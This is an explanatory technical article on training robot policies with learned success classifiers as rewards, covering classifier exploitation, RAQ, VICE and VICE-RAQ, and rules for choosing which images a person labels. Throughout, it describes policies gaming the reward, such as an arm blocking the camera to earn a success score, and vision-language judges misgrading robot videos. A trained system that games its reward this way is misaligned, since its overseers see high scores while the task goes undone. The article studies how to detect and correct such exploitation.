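# Asking People to Label the States a Success Classifier Rates Highly

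## Why a learned success classifier needs labels during training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves at a task by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number (the reward) for the situation it has reached, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total future reward. In robotics, the policy is the rule that turns what the robot observes into its next movement, and in recent work it is usually a neural network. Because a physical robot arm gathers experience slowly, many algorithms also store past experience in a replay buffer and train the policy on it repeatedly.

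The reward often comes from a program written for the task, but it can also come from a success classifier, a second learned model that takes a camera image and outputs the probability that the task is done. A learned reward has errors, and training tends to steer the robot towards some of them. One remedy is to show a person a few of the robot's images during training, ask whether each one shows success, and retrain the classifier on the answers.

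### A reward computed from camera images

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh et al., 2019) describes a real robot arm that must push a mug onto a coaster and sees the table only through a camera. The training algorithm needs a reward for each situation the arm reaches. *Real World Robot Learning* (Singh, 2021) contrasts video games, which already keep a score, with folding a shirt, which provides no such signal. Pushing the mug doesn't provide one either. A programmer could define the reward as minus the distance between the mug and the coaster, but the program would then need to know where both objects are, and the camera provides only pixels.

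So somebody has to build a vision system that locates mugs and coasters, or surround the table with extra sensors. Singh and colleagues mention thermal cameras for tracking fluids and motion capture for tracking objects. This work has to be repeated for every new task. They also point out that it is slightly absurd, because the appeal of learning directly from images was that nobody would need to design a perception system, and now the reward requires one.

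To train a success classifier, the user only supplies pictures, some showing the mug on the coaster and others showing it elsewhere. A neural network learns to tell the two kinds apart, then outputs a score between 0 and 1 for any new image.

The score could serve as the reward as it stands, but Singh and colleagues use its natural logarithm. The reasoning goes back to Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, who treat "the task is done" as an event $e_t$ that has some probability at each time step $t$, and define the reward in state $s_t$ as

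$$r(s_t) = \log p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t).$$

Each reward is the logarithm of a probability, so the sum of the rewards over an attempt is the log-probability that the event holds at every step. A policy that maximises this sum will get the mug onto the coaster early and leave it there. Fu and colleagues also derive a version for events that need to happen only once. No reward can exceed 0. A score of 0.97 gives a reward of −0.03, a score of 0.5 gives −0.69, and a score of 0.03 gives −3.51.

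The logarithm magnifies differences between low probabilities much more than differences between high ones. An increase from 0.001 to 0.03 is small in probability but adds 3.4 to the reward, which helps a policy that is still far from the goal. An increase from 0.97 to 0.999 adds only 0.03. If the classifier gives 0.999 to a mug on the coaster and 0.97 to an image where the mug is nowhere near it, the policy has almost no incentive to prefer the true success and is likely to learn whichever is easier to reach. Applying a threshold to the score does not help. The system in *PAKT* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for any score above 0.85 and 0 otherwise, so a failure that scores above 0.85 gets the same reward as a success.

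### How a policy exploits a fixed classifier

Suppose the user trains the mug classifier on a few hundred photographs until it classifies them all correctly, then stops training it. The photographs cover a small part of what the camera could show. None of them shows the forearm stretched across the lens, hiding the coaster. The network still outputs a score for such an image, but no training example constrained that score. Some scores for unfamiliar images will be too low and others too high.

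When the arm starts to practise, its movements are close to random and most images score around 0.03. By chance, one attempt ends with the forearm in front of the coaster, and the classifier outputs 0.9. The algorithm makes the movements that led there more likely. The next attempts end nearby, and a few score even higher. Soon the arm reliably stops in front of the camera, and the reward curve looks excellent even though the mug hasn't moved. This failure, called classifier exploitation, can happen without any fault in the learning algorithm, which has maximised the reward it was given.

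In an example from *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019), a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. It ended up moving its arm in a peculiar way that none of the negative examples covered, and the classifier output a success probability of 1.0 even though the task was not done.

A classifier's false positives, which are failures it scores as successes, affect training differently from its false negatives, which are successes it scores as failures. *RoboReward* (2026) documents both in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model asked to grade robot videos from 1 to 5. The model gave a 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy belonged, and a 2 to a robot that had successfully pulled a drawer open. During training, the policy learns to seek out false positives, so the robot reaches them more and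 more often. The policy learns to avoid false negatives, but if the classifier wrongly gives a low score to the mug on the left half of the coaster, the arm can still learn to push it onto the right half.

*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) tested the effect of reward errors by randomly corrupting a correct reward, so that some fraction of failures were rewarded or some fraction of successes were not. Performance fell sharply as the false-positive rate rose, while false negatives did much less harm. A learned classifier's errors are probably worse than these random ones, because they occur in particular states that a policy can learn to reach, and they persist until the classifier is retrained. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) also found false positives more harmful than false negatives, using rewards for following written instructions. An agent with no instruction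 reward, which is equivalent to a false negative on every success, did better than agents whose reward model produced false positives.

False negatives are tolerable only if the policy can find some other success that scores well. If the classifier rejects every image of the mug on the coaster, for example because the afternoon light has changed, the policy has no high-scoring success to learn from.

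A false positive can do damage during training without being the highest-scoring outcome. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for training that penalises the policy for straying from its starting behaviour. Under this rule, the ideal new policy multiplies the frequency of each outcome by the exponential of its reward (scaled by the strength of the penalty) and then renormalises. A false positive therefore becomes more frequent if it scores better than the outcomes it competes with.

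With the log-score as reward, a penalty of strength 1 and one score per attempt, training multiplies each outcome's share of attempts by its score and then rescales the shares to total 100%, because the exponential of a log-score is the score itself. An untrained arm might leave the mug untouched in 90% of attempts (score 0.03), put it on the coaster in 5% (score 0.97), and hide the coaster behind its forearm in 5% (also 0.97). After training, the shares become 22%, 39% and 39%, so success and exploitation each grow almost eightfold. If the classifier scores the hidden coaster at only 0.5, that outcome still grows from 5% of attempts to 25%, because it mostly replaces attempts that leave the mug untouched.

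Luo and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a policy to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores robot videos. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer openings rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer openings roughly unchanged. On a real Franka arm, the policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before Robometer training and 24.2% after.

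A test of the reward model before training would not have caused much concern. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, because most failures at that stage were attempts that had got nowhere, which are easy to recognise. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, a success scored higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Even a policy that isn't rewarded for fooling a classifier can reach states that the classifier's test images don't cover. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to place a cube in a tray, using only outcomes that the simulator confirmed as successes. A fixed vision-language model judged the same attempts through a low camera in front of the tray, but its judgments did not affect training. Training raised the success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. Among attempts that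 ended with the cube still in the gripper above the tray floor, the share that the model accepted as successes also rose, from 31.1% to 50.0%.

The cause appears to be geometric. The gap under the cube is hard to see from a low camera when the cube is below the tray's rim, and the trained policy's remaining failures were more often at that height. In a separate probe, the judge accepted none of 160 cubes held above the rim and 148 of 160 held below it. The original test images for that camera included only the higher position, and the judge accepted no failures in them. The trained policy was still safer in absolute terms, since accepted failures of this kind fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts. But the original test had covered only failures that the trained policy had largely stopped producing.

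### Between labelling everything and labelling nothing

A person could prevent all of this by labelling every image the robot records. The person would then be the reward function, as Singh remarks, and the classifier would be unnecessary. At one image per second, an hour of practice would require 3,600 labels.

The opposite extreme is to label images only before training. The negative examples then have to cover every part of the space that the robot might visit, and they are hard to collect because the images that matter depend on a policy that does not exist yet. In simulation, Fu and colleagues took their negatives from a robot moving at random. With that classifier as its reward, a four-legged robot that had to crawl to a point 3 metres away finished on average 2.71 metres short of it. A simulated arm failed to push a cylinder to its target, although the classifier had seen 10,000 examples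 of success. We cannot tell from the final distances whether these policies had found false positives or whether the classifier had failed to give them more reward as they got closer to the goal. Either way, random movement had not produced the negatives that the classifier needed. Their own method, VICE, draws negatives automatically from the current policy's behaviour, but by Singh's account it needs thousands of positive examples at the start.

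With active queries, the learning system selects a few of the states the robot has reached, a person labels them, and the classifier trains on the answers. The labels therefore come from states the current policy reaches, including false positives that nobody could have foreseen.

The approach predates image classifiers of this kind. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, used it to teach a five-fingered robot hand to grasp a small box weighted with metal bars. They reasoned that people who cannot write down a reward function, or demonstrate a movement well, can often still rate an attempt. A human expert rated each selected grasp between −1000 and 1000. The researchers fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, to these ratings and used it to estimate the reward of all other grasps from the forces at the fingertips.

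After every batch of 15 attempts the system picked out the attempt most likely to beat the best rating so far. If the expert had already rated it, the questions stopped until the next batch. If not, the system compared its uncertainty about that attempt, $\sigma$, with the estimated noise in the expert's ratings, which has variance $\beta$, and asked only if

$$\sigma / \sqrt{\beta} > \lambda,$$

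where $\lambda$ is a threshold that the designers set to 3 on the real robot. The robot then repeated the grasp for the expert to see, the model absorbed the rating, and the search for a candidate began again.

The hand learned to grasp the box in all three trials of 150 attempts each. The trials took 6, 12 and 27 ratings, respectively. The third took the most because a thumb joint broke after about 80 attempts. The old grasp no longer worked, so the policy moved on to grasps unlike any the expert had rated, and the number of rating requests jumped. Ratings collected beforehand would have been of little use at that point. However, three trials with one object are weak evidence, and fingertip forces are a few manually chosen numbers, which are much easier to model than a camera image.

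In 2019, Singh and colleagues applied the idea to images in a method called reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ). They replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network and asked the person whether an image shows success, yes or no. This answer conveys less information than a rating. Daniel and colleagues had chosen numerical ratings partly because a simple comparison conveys a single bit, while psychological experiments suggest that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits in one judgement. However, a yes-or-no answer does not require the person to keep a scale consistent, and the robot need not repeat anything because the person looks at a still picture. The answer also has the same form as the examples the user supplied at the start, so it can be added directly to the classifier's training set. Singh and colleagues report using 25 to 75 such answers per task, in addition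 to about 80 initial images.

The Gaussian process conveniently provided a measure of its own uncertainty. RAQ instead uses an ordinary neural classifier, which outputs only a score, and selects its questions by that score.

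## Running the query loop

RAQ alternates between training the policy on the classifier's log-score and training the classifier on a person's answers. It trains the policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that can learn from experience from earlier versions of the policy. The algorithm also trains a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward an action will eventually lead to.

### RAQ step by step

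The steps below follow the listing in Singh's thesis.

1. Collect seed examples. Give each image the label 1 if it shows success and 0 if it does not. Together they form the training set $\mathcal{D}$.
2. Train the classifier $g$ on $\mathcal{D}$.
3. Let the policy control the robot for a number of steps. Store each state, the action taken there and the state that followed in the replay buffer, without a reward.
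4. Draw a batch from the buffer. Compute the reward of each state as $\log p_g(y=1 \mid s)$, using the classifier as it now stands, and update the policy and the critic. Repeat for as many batches as planned.
5. If no query is due, return to step 3.
6. If a query is due, find the state with the highest score among all those seen since the last query.
7. Show its image to a person and ask whether the task is done.
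8. Add the image to $\mathcal{D}$, with the label 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no".
9. Continue training $g$ on the enlarged set, then return to step 3. Stop when the policy has converged or the budget of time or labels has run out.

The positive seed examples require no demonstration. A person can put the mug on the coaster by hand, photograph it, move it slightly and photograph it again. RAQ also needs some failures at the start, because a classifier cannot learn from successes alone. Images of the robot moving at random, which Fu and colleagues used for their fixed classifier, are one easy source. They will miss most of the states that the classifier could mistake for successes, but the queries are supposed to find those.

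Step 4 computes rewards when the policy trains, not when the robot acts, so each answer also changes the rewards for old experience. In the example of the robot that hides the coaster behind its forearm, each such state scores 0.9 at first and earns a reward of −0.11. After the person answers "no" and the classifier trains on that answer, the score drops to, say, 0.02. Every stored state of this kind then earns −3.91 whenever it comes up in a batch, even if it was recorded an hour earlier. If the buffer had kept the original rewards, the policy would have kept learning from hundreds of records in which hiding the coaster earned a high reward. The behaviour doesn't vanish at once, because the critic still needs some training before its estimates reflect the new rewards.

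In RAQ the classifier changes only when a person answers a query. The reward is therefore fixed between queries, and the policy can exploit a false positive for that whole interval. Each "no" also adds only one image to the training set, even if the robot has recorded five hundred similar ones. If the classifier doesn't generalise from that image to the rest, another image of the forearm will probably score highest at the next query, and the person will have to reject the same kind of false positive again.

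The other five hundred images never reach the classifier. Singh estimates that RAQ uses barely 0.1% of what the robot records, since a person answers tens of questions during a run of tens of thousands of steps or more. VICE, which Fu and colleagues published a year earlier, uses all of this data and requires no questions.

### How VICE gets its negatives

In VICE, the classifier learns to distinguish the user's success examples from the states the current policy produces. Both the policy and the classifier start out random. In each cycle, the policy acts, the classifier trains with the resulting states as negatives and the user's examples as positives, and the policy then trains on the new reward. When the policy gets a high score by putting a forearm in front of the lens, the forearm images enter the next round of training as failures, and their score falls without anyone having to foresee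 them or look at them.

*SERL* (2024), a software package for robotic reinforcement learning, compares this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Here the policy plays the part of the generator. The classifier is the discriminator, and Fu and colleagues give it a particular form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp(f(s,a))}{\exp(f(s,a)) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

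$D$ is the estimated probability that a state $s$ and action $a$ came from the user's examples rather than from the policy. $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability density that the current policy gives to that action in that state. The program can compute it from the policy network, so it only has to learn $f$. $D$ is above one half exactly when $\exp(f)$ is larger than $\pi(a \mid s)$.

The reason for this form becomes clearer after taking the log-odds, which Fu and colleagues use as the reward:

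$$\log D - \log(1-D) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The second term on the right is large for actions that the policy rarely chooses, so it encourages varied behaviour. The first term, $f$, concerns the task. In theory, once the alternation has converged, $f$ equals the log-probability that the event has happened, which RAQ gets directly from its classifier. Before convergence, $f$ is the output of a network that the formula doesn't constrain, so it can exceed 0, unlike a log-probability.

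In simulation, the fresh negatives brought the four-legged robot much closer to its target. It stopped 2.71 metres short with a fixed classifier but came within 0.64 metres with VICE, averaged over five runs.

However, VICE also labels the policy's successes as failures. This hardly matters early in training, when the policy almost never succeeds. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, describe what happens later in adversarial imitation learning, a closely related family of methods that compares the policy with expert demonstrations. As the policy improves, more of the states labelled as negatives are real successes. The discriminator can then tell them from the demonstrations only by features unrelated to the task, such as the lighting. This is easy when there are few positives. For example, a network can memorise 80 photographs of a mug on a coaster, including the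 shadows, and give every new success a low score because it is not one of the 80.

A large and varied set of positives makes memorising harder. Fu and colleagues used 500 success states for the four-legged robot, whose observations were joint angles and coordinates, 1,000 for a maze seen from above, and 10,000 for the arm that pushed a cylinder. Singh's thesis gives inconsistent figures for the general case, "several thousand" in one place and around 50,000 for image observations in another. Taking even several thousand photographs by hand would be a lot of work.

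### Two changes that made VICE usable on a robot

The original VICE trained its policy with an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from the current policy's latest data and then discards that data. According to Singh, VICE needed millions of steps, too many for a physical arm. Soft actor-critic needs far fewer because it reuses past data from a replay buffer, but switching to it caused two problems for the classifier.

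The first was where to get negatives. VICE calls for states from the current policy, but most states in the buffer come from older ones. The standard correction is importance weighting, which weights each stored sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policies that produced it. These weights are hard to estimate and can be very uneven. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* omits them and samples negatives directly from the buffer. It justifies this with earlier work on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which found that this type of algorithm could work without the weights both in theory and in practice.

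Drawing negatives from the buffer also keeps old exploits in the classifier's training data. If the negatives came only from the current policy, a trick that the robot gave up an hour ago would drop out of training, and its score could rise again. But a buffer can also hold experience that was never an attempt at the task. *REBOOT* (2023), which used VICE to train a robot hand, started with a buffer full of data from other tasks and objects. A new classifier trained in the ordinary way would probably have given almost all of that data a negligible reward, so the robot would have learned little from it.

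The second problem was that $D$ takes an action as well as a state, and a photograph of a mug on a coaster shows no action. It would be odd to ask the user which motor command belongs to the photograph, so for each positive image $s^E$, the program samples an action from the current policy, $a^E \sim \pi(a \mid s^E)$, and gives the pair to the discriminator. Singh argues that this doesn't change where training ends up, because at convergence the policy behaves as an expert would and its sampled actions have the same distribution as the expert's real ones. The argument applies only at convergence; early in training, the sampled actions are whatever an untrained policy would do when the task is already finished.

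The reward is then just $f(s)$, a function of the image. It omits the log-density term because soft actor-critic already includes a bonus for varied actions.

### What VICE-RAQ does with an answer

VICE-RAQ is this modified VICE with queries added. The user supplies only examples of success, about 80 on the real robot and 10 in simulation. The classifier trains throughout the run, on positives from $\mathcal{D}$ and negatives from the buffer. When a query is due, the program picks the state with the highest $f$ among those visited since the last query and shows it to the user.

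If the answer is "yes", the image joins the positives. If the answer is "no", nothing happens, because the image is in the buffer and the classifier already treats it as a failure.

| | RAQ | Original VICE | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied before training | Successes and some failures | 500 to 10,000 successes | 10 to 80 successes |
| Source of negatives | Supplied failures and "no" answers | Current policy | Replay buffer |
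| Classifier trains | At the start and after each answer | In every round | In every round |
| Effect of "yes" | Adds a positive | No queries | Adds a positive |
| Effect of "no" | Adds a negative | No queries | None |

In RAQ, a person's "no" is the only protection against a false positive. The buffer provides that protection in VICE-RAQ, and the person's answers mainly correct the labels of real successes that the buffer has marked as failures.

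Labelling mistakes also affect the two methods differently. If the person wrongly rejects a success, RAQ trains the classifier on it as a negative, while VICE-RAQ only wastes a question. Wrongly accepting a failure harms both methods, because the image comes from behaviour that the policy already produces and the classifier already scores highly. VICE-RAQ at least continues to train on that behaviour as a negative.

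### How a few answers rescue a success

A simplified calculation shows how much a "yes" can do. It uses a plain classifier that looks only at the state, without the policy term in VICE's discriminator, and trains on balanced batches, half from the positives and half from the buffer. Let $q_+$ be the share of the positives that show a certain kind of state, and $q_-$ the share of the buffer that shows it. For that kind of state, the average training loss is proportional to

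$$-q_+ \log D - q_- \log(1-D).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives the best possible output,

$$D^\star = \frac{q_+}{q_+ + q_-}.$$

*DiVeR* (2026), which trains a classifier to rank a robot's candidate actions, derives the same formula for separating successful from failed attempts. The problem in VICE-RAQ arises because $q_-$ includes successes, whereas the negatives in *DiVeR* are actual failures.

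One of the tasks for the real robot was to put a book into any of several empty slots on a shelf. Suppose that 1 of the 80 seed photographs shows a book in the left-hand slot, and that the robot has begun to use that slot, so that such images make up 5% of the buffer. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) The score for a book in the left-hand slot is then

$$\frac{1/80}{1/80 + 0.05} = 0.20,$$

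although the task is done. Now the person sees ten of these images over the course of training and answers "yes" to each. The left-hand slot accounts for 11 of 90 positives, and its score rises to

$$\frac{11/90}{11/90 + 0.05} = 0.71.$$

The log-score reward rises from −1.61 to −0.34. The first answer raises the score to 0.33, and the fourth raises it above 0.5. If the other slots account for the remaining 79 seed photographs and another 5% of the buffer, their combined score falls only from 0.952 to 0.946.

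Ten answers can have this effect because there are so few positives. One image is more than 1% of a set of 80 but 0.005% of a buffer of 20,000. If the user had supplied 10,000 positives with the same proportions, ten more would have moved the score only from 0.20 to 0.21.

The forearm in front of the lens appears in no positive example, so its $q_+$ is 0. Its best score is therefore also 0, however small its share of the buffer, and no one has to reject it.

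The rescue does not last if the policy keeps improving, because each new success also enters the buffer as a negative. The scores for the left-hand slot depend on both quantities:

| "Yes" answers | 5% of the buffer | 20% of the buffer | 50% of the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

After ten answers, a robot that has learned to use the left-hand slot half the time returns to the score it had before anyone answered. A falling score for real successes can therefore be a sign of progress. For the same reason, the score in VICE-RAQ is not the probability that the task is done, and a fixed threshold on it would mean different things at different times.

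This effect is weaker because the buffer keeps old images. Suppose a robot has recorded 20,000 images and started putting books into the left-hand slot only in the last 1,000 steps, reaching that state in half of them. Those 500 images are 2.5% of the buffer, and with one seed photograph the slot scores 0.33. If the negatives came only from the latest 1,000 steps, as in the original VICE, the slot would make up 50% of them and score 0.02. So drawing negatives from the buffer, which Singh and colleagues did to save robot time, probably also leaves more time for a query to find a new kind of success before the classifier learns to score it low.

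A success that scores only 0.02 can be hard for the policy to distinguish from a failure. A real network gives similar images similar scores, so a book in the left-hand slot and a book stuck halfway into it may both score about 0.02. The low score would matter less with an ideal classifier, which would still score every failure 0. Differences in score between successes also affect the policy. It may carry the book past the nearest slot to one that scores higher, or fail to learn the task from starting positions where only the left-hand slot is within easy reach.

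The same property of networks lets a query discover a kind of success that no seed photograph shows. The formula gives such a state a score of 0, so a system that queries its highest-scoring state would never select it. In practice, the network will usually score it above 0 because it resembles the other successes. A single "yes" then makes it 1 of 81 positives, which gives it a score of 0.20 if it makes up 5% of the buffer. Including at least one seed photograph of every kind of success is an easy way to avoid depending on this resemblance.

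The policy term omitted from the calculation can shift these values. If the actions in the buffer resemble those of the current policy, $f$ is higher in states where the policy puts most of its probability on one action than in states where it spreads probability over several, even when $q_+$ and $q_-$ are the same.

### Correcting the mislabelled successes without a person

Xu and Denil correct the mislabelling statistically. They treat the policy's experience as unlabelled, a mixture of successes and failures in unknown places. If a fraction $\eta$ of it consists of successes, then the classifier's average loss on true failures, $R^0_{\text{fail}}$, follows from quantities that can be measured:

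$$(1-\eta)\,R^0_{\text{fail}} = R^0_{\text{buffer}} - \eta\, R^0_{\text{pos}}.$$

Here $R^0$ is the loss from treating a set of states as failures. The method calculates this loss for the whole buffer, then subtracts the hidden successes' contribution, which it estimates from the known positives. With a flexible network the difference can become negative, a sign of overfitting, so the training objective limits how far it can fall. On two robotic manipulation tasks with image input, the method did much better than adversarial imitation that treated all of the policy's experience as negative.

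The subtraction doesn't require anyone to answer questions, but it assumes that the successes in the buffer look like a random sample of the known positives. That assumption fails for the bookshelf. Suppose 10% of the buffer is successes, half of them in the left-hand slot. For a state with buffer share $u$, the best output under this objective is $\eta q_+ / u$, capped at 1. The slots that the seed photographs cover well reach that cap, but the left-hand slot gets $0.1 \times 0.0125 / 0.05 = 0.025$. The correction therefore still gives a low score to the success that the robot found without the user's photographs. Ten "yes" answers would raise the left-hand slot's output to 0.24. The two remedies are compatible, though Xu and Denil did not test them together, and someone has to choose $\eta$, which changes as the policy improves.

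### Settings that affect the reward

A classifier can also become too accurate to guide the robot. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) points out that telling goal images from the policy's images is much easier than reaching the goal, especially early in training. The classifier soon separates the two sets almost perfectly, so every state short of success scores about the same and the robot gets no indication that it is getting closer. The paper therefore calls it critical to regularise the classifier, that is, to keep it from fitting its training data too closely.

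A gradual reward can work better than a strictly correct one. Fu and colleagues also trained the four-legged robot with the true reward, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside. The robot finished an average of 1.61 metres from the target, compared with 0.64 metres for VICE, although results with the true reward varied widely between runs.

VICE-RAQ regularises its classifier with mixup, a technique from *mixup* (2017). Instead of single images, the classifier trains on blends of two images and of their labels:

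$$\tilde{s} = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda) s_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j.$$

For each blend, the program draws a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 from $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$, where a larger $\alpha$ gives more blends near half and half. A picture made of 70% mug on the coaster and 30% mug at the edge of the table looks like a double exposure, and its label is 0.7. The robot will never see such a picture, but the program uses these blends to make the score change steadily between success and failure instead of jumping.

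Singh reports experiments indicating that mixup makes the learned reward smoother and easier for the policy to learn from. Mixup may also help VICE-RAQ because the successes in the buffer all have wrong labels, and *mixup* found that networks trained this way memorise fewer wrong labels. However, those experiments used ordinary classification data, and the wrong labels in a buffer are not scattered at random but fall on the states that matter most.

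Mixup also makes the scores in the bookshelf example approximate. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) works through a small case with two inputs, one labeled positive a quarter of the time and the other three quarters of the time. Ordinary training of a logistic model reproduces these frequencies exactly, but mixup pulls both scores towards one half. The blended labels lie on a straight line between the two inputs, while the model's output follows a curve that is slightly too steep for them, so mixup flattens the curve.

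The classifier, the policy and the critic use the same small network, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers of 256 units. The code released with the 2019 paper has one command with an option to select VICE-RAQ, VICE, RAQ or a fixed classifier, so anyone adapting it to a new task can check whether the queries help.

Another setting is the number of classifier updates per 1,000 robot steps. More updates would suppress a new false positive sooner, but they would also sharpen the boundary that mixup is meant to soften and make the classifier more likely to memorise its few positives. The speed of suppression also depends on how often the robot returns to the state that causes the false positive. Suppose the classifier receives ten updates per 1,000 steps and each draws 128 negatives from a buffer of 50,000 images, for a total of 1,280. A false positive that appears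 in a single image has about a 3% chance of being drawn. If the robot has spent half of its last 1,000 steps in that state, the updates will draw about 13 examples, and more in each round for as long as the robot keeps going back.

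## Choosing which states to show

RAQ and VICE-RAQ always show the person the highest-scoring state since the last query. In active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system selects the examples that people label, the standard choice is instead the example whose predicted label is least certain. The two rules can pick very different images from the same hour of practice, and a run allows only a few dozen queries.

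### The two rules

Write $p(s)$ for the score of a state and $S$ for the set of states since the last query. The top-score rule in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* selects

$$s^\star = \arg\max_{s \in S} \; \log p(s).$$

The logarithm does not change which state ranks highest, so the rule selects the state with the highest score. VICE-RAQ uses $f(s)$ in place of $\log p(s)$.

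The uncertainty rule in its simplest form selects the state with the highest entropy,

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With one classifier and two possible labels, entropy is 1 bit at a score of 0.5 and falls to 0 at scores of 0 and 1. The state with the highest entropy is therefore the one whose score is nearest to 0.5. Scores of 0.03 and 0.97 have the same entropy, so they count as equally certain.

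A score of 0.5 may mean that an image is a borderline case, or that the classifier has never seen anything like it. Several classifiers, trained on the same labels from different random starting points, can help to tell these apart. If there are $M$ of them with scores $p_m$ and mean score $\bar{p}$, a common measure of their disagreement is

$$H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

When four classifiers all output 0.5, the disagreement is 0. When two output 0.95 and two output 0.05, the mean is still 0.5 but the disagreement is 0.71 bits.

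If every score in the pool is below 0.5, the highest score is also the one nearest to 0.5, so the top-score rule picks the same state as the entropy rule. This is likely early in training, when the robot has not yet reached any state that looks like success.

### Five images of a mug

Suppose the robot that pushes a mug onto a coaster has produced five kinds of image since the last query. The scores are illustrative. As in the real experiment, the mug must end up completely within the coaster, so a mug that is half on counts as a failure.

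| Image | Task done? | Score | Reward | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug beside the coaster | No | 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| Mug on the coaster | Yes | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Mug half on the coaster | No | 0.52 | −0.65 | 0.999 |
| View blocked by the arm | Not visible | 0.50 | −0.69 | 1 |
| Mug far away | No | 0.03 | −3.51 | 0.19 |

At present the policy earns slightly more for leaving the mug beside the coaster than for putting it on.

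The top-score rule picks the image of the mug beside the coaster, and the person answers "no". RAQ then adds the image to the negatives. If retraining lowers its score to 0.05, its reward drops to −3.00, so one answer has removed the false positive and the mug on the coaster becomes the best outcome available. If nothing else changes, the next question shows that state.

The uncertainty rule first picks the blocked view. Suppose the person, who cannot see the coaster, answers "no" to any image that doesn't show success. This removes an exploit the policy might have used later, but the mug beside the coaster, a false positive, still scores 0.97. The second question shows the mug half on the coaster, and the person answers "no" again. The third shows it on the coaster, and the "yes" might raise the real success to 0.98, a reward only 0.01 higher than the false positive's. The false positive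 has no chance of being shown until the fourth question, and even then it ties with the mug far away, because scores of 0.97 and 0.03 have the same entropy.

This count assumes that each answer changes the score of only one kind of image. Real networks generalise, which could help either rule. A "no" to the half-on mug may also lower the score of the mug beside the coaster, which is even further from success. The uncertainty rule would then fix the reward in two questions and also teach the classifier where the boundary lies. But a "no" to the mug beside the coaster may also lower the score of the mug on the coaster, since the two pictures differ only in a small patch of an 84 × 84-pixel image.

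In VICE-RAQ, a "no" changes nothing, so the top-score rule would waste one question before the first useful "yes", and the uncertainty rule would waste two.

### The argument for the highest score

Singh and colleagues defend the top-score rule in two short paragraphs. Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. The queries should stop the policy from exploiting the classifier, which means removing false positives. The classifier does not have to be accurate everywhere.
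2. Only a state with a high score can be a false positive.
3. The policy tries to reach states with high scores, so it will find the false positives.
4. Failures are much easier to obtain than successes, so the questions should go to states that might be successes.

It follows that the highest-scoring state is the best one to show.

The claim about the aim has good support, since false positives did far more damage than false negatives when researchers corrupted a correct reward at random. But the reward must also guide the robot before its first success, and the logarithm magnifies errors in low scores. If a dead end scores 0.03 when it should score 0.001, the top-score rule will not select it for labeling as long as the robot keeps reaching states that score higher.

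If a threshold separates successes from failures, then by definition only high-scoring states can be false positives. But the log-score reward has no threshold, so a trick that scores only 0.5 can still spread if most other attempts score lower, as in the earlier calculation with the forearm. The top-score rule works better here than its justification suggests, because it has no threshold either. If the best recent state scores 0.5, the person sees that state. The rule misses a false positive with a middling score only when the robot reached a higher-scoring state in the same interval.

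The policy seeks out high scores, but the rule doesn't account for how often the policy finds them. Suppose a reflection on the lens scores 0.99 in one frame, while the forearm trick scores 0.97 in five hundred frames. The rule selects the reflection, which the policy probably can't reproduce, and leaves the forearm trick for the next query. One could group similar images and favor large groups, or consider only the last frame of each attempt, but the published algorithm does neither.

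An untrained robot produces thousands of images of a mug nowhere near the coaster, but near misses are much rarer and more useful for training the classifier. In RAQ, the classifier gets near misses only from the seed examples and the "no" answers. In VICE-RAQ, the buffer contains every near miss the robot produces, correctly labelled, so the premise that failures are plentiful holds fully. But the buffer also suppresses false positives, which were the original reason for the top-score rule, so the person's remaining job is to find successes mislabelled as failures.

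The top-score rule may not be good at finding successes that the classifier misses. In the earlier bookshelf example, the slots that the seed photographs covered well scored 0.95, and the left-hand slot, with one photograph, scored 0.20. If the robot uses both kinds of slot between two queries, the top-score rule shows a well-covered slot, and a "yes" adds another picture of a success that the classifier already recognises. The uncertainty rule would show the left-hand slot, because its entropy is 0.72 bits, compared with 0.29 for a well-covered slot. The top-score rule shows the left-hand slot only after an interval in which the robot used no other slot. This does happen, because the arm starts from random positions, but it means that finding a missed success depends partly on luck.

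The argument has little empirical support. Singh and colleagues report that the entropy rule did not produce very good results and that the top-score rule was the most effective they found, but they give no success rates, learning curves or number of runs for that comparison. Their published experiments compare methods with and without queries, but all the queries use the top-score rule, so the results can't show how much the choice of rule contributed.

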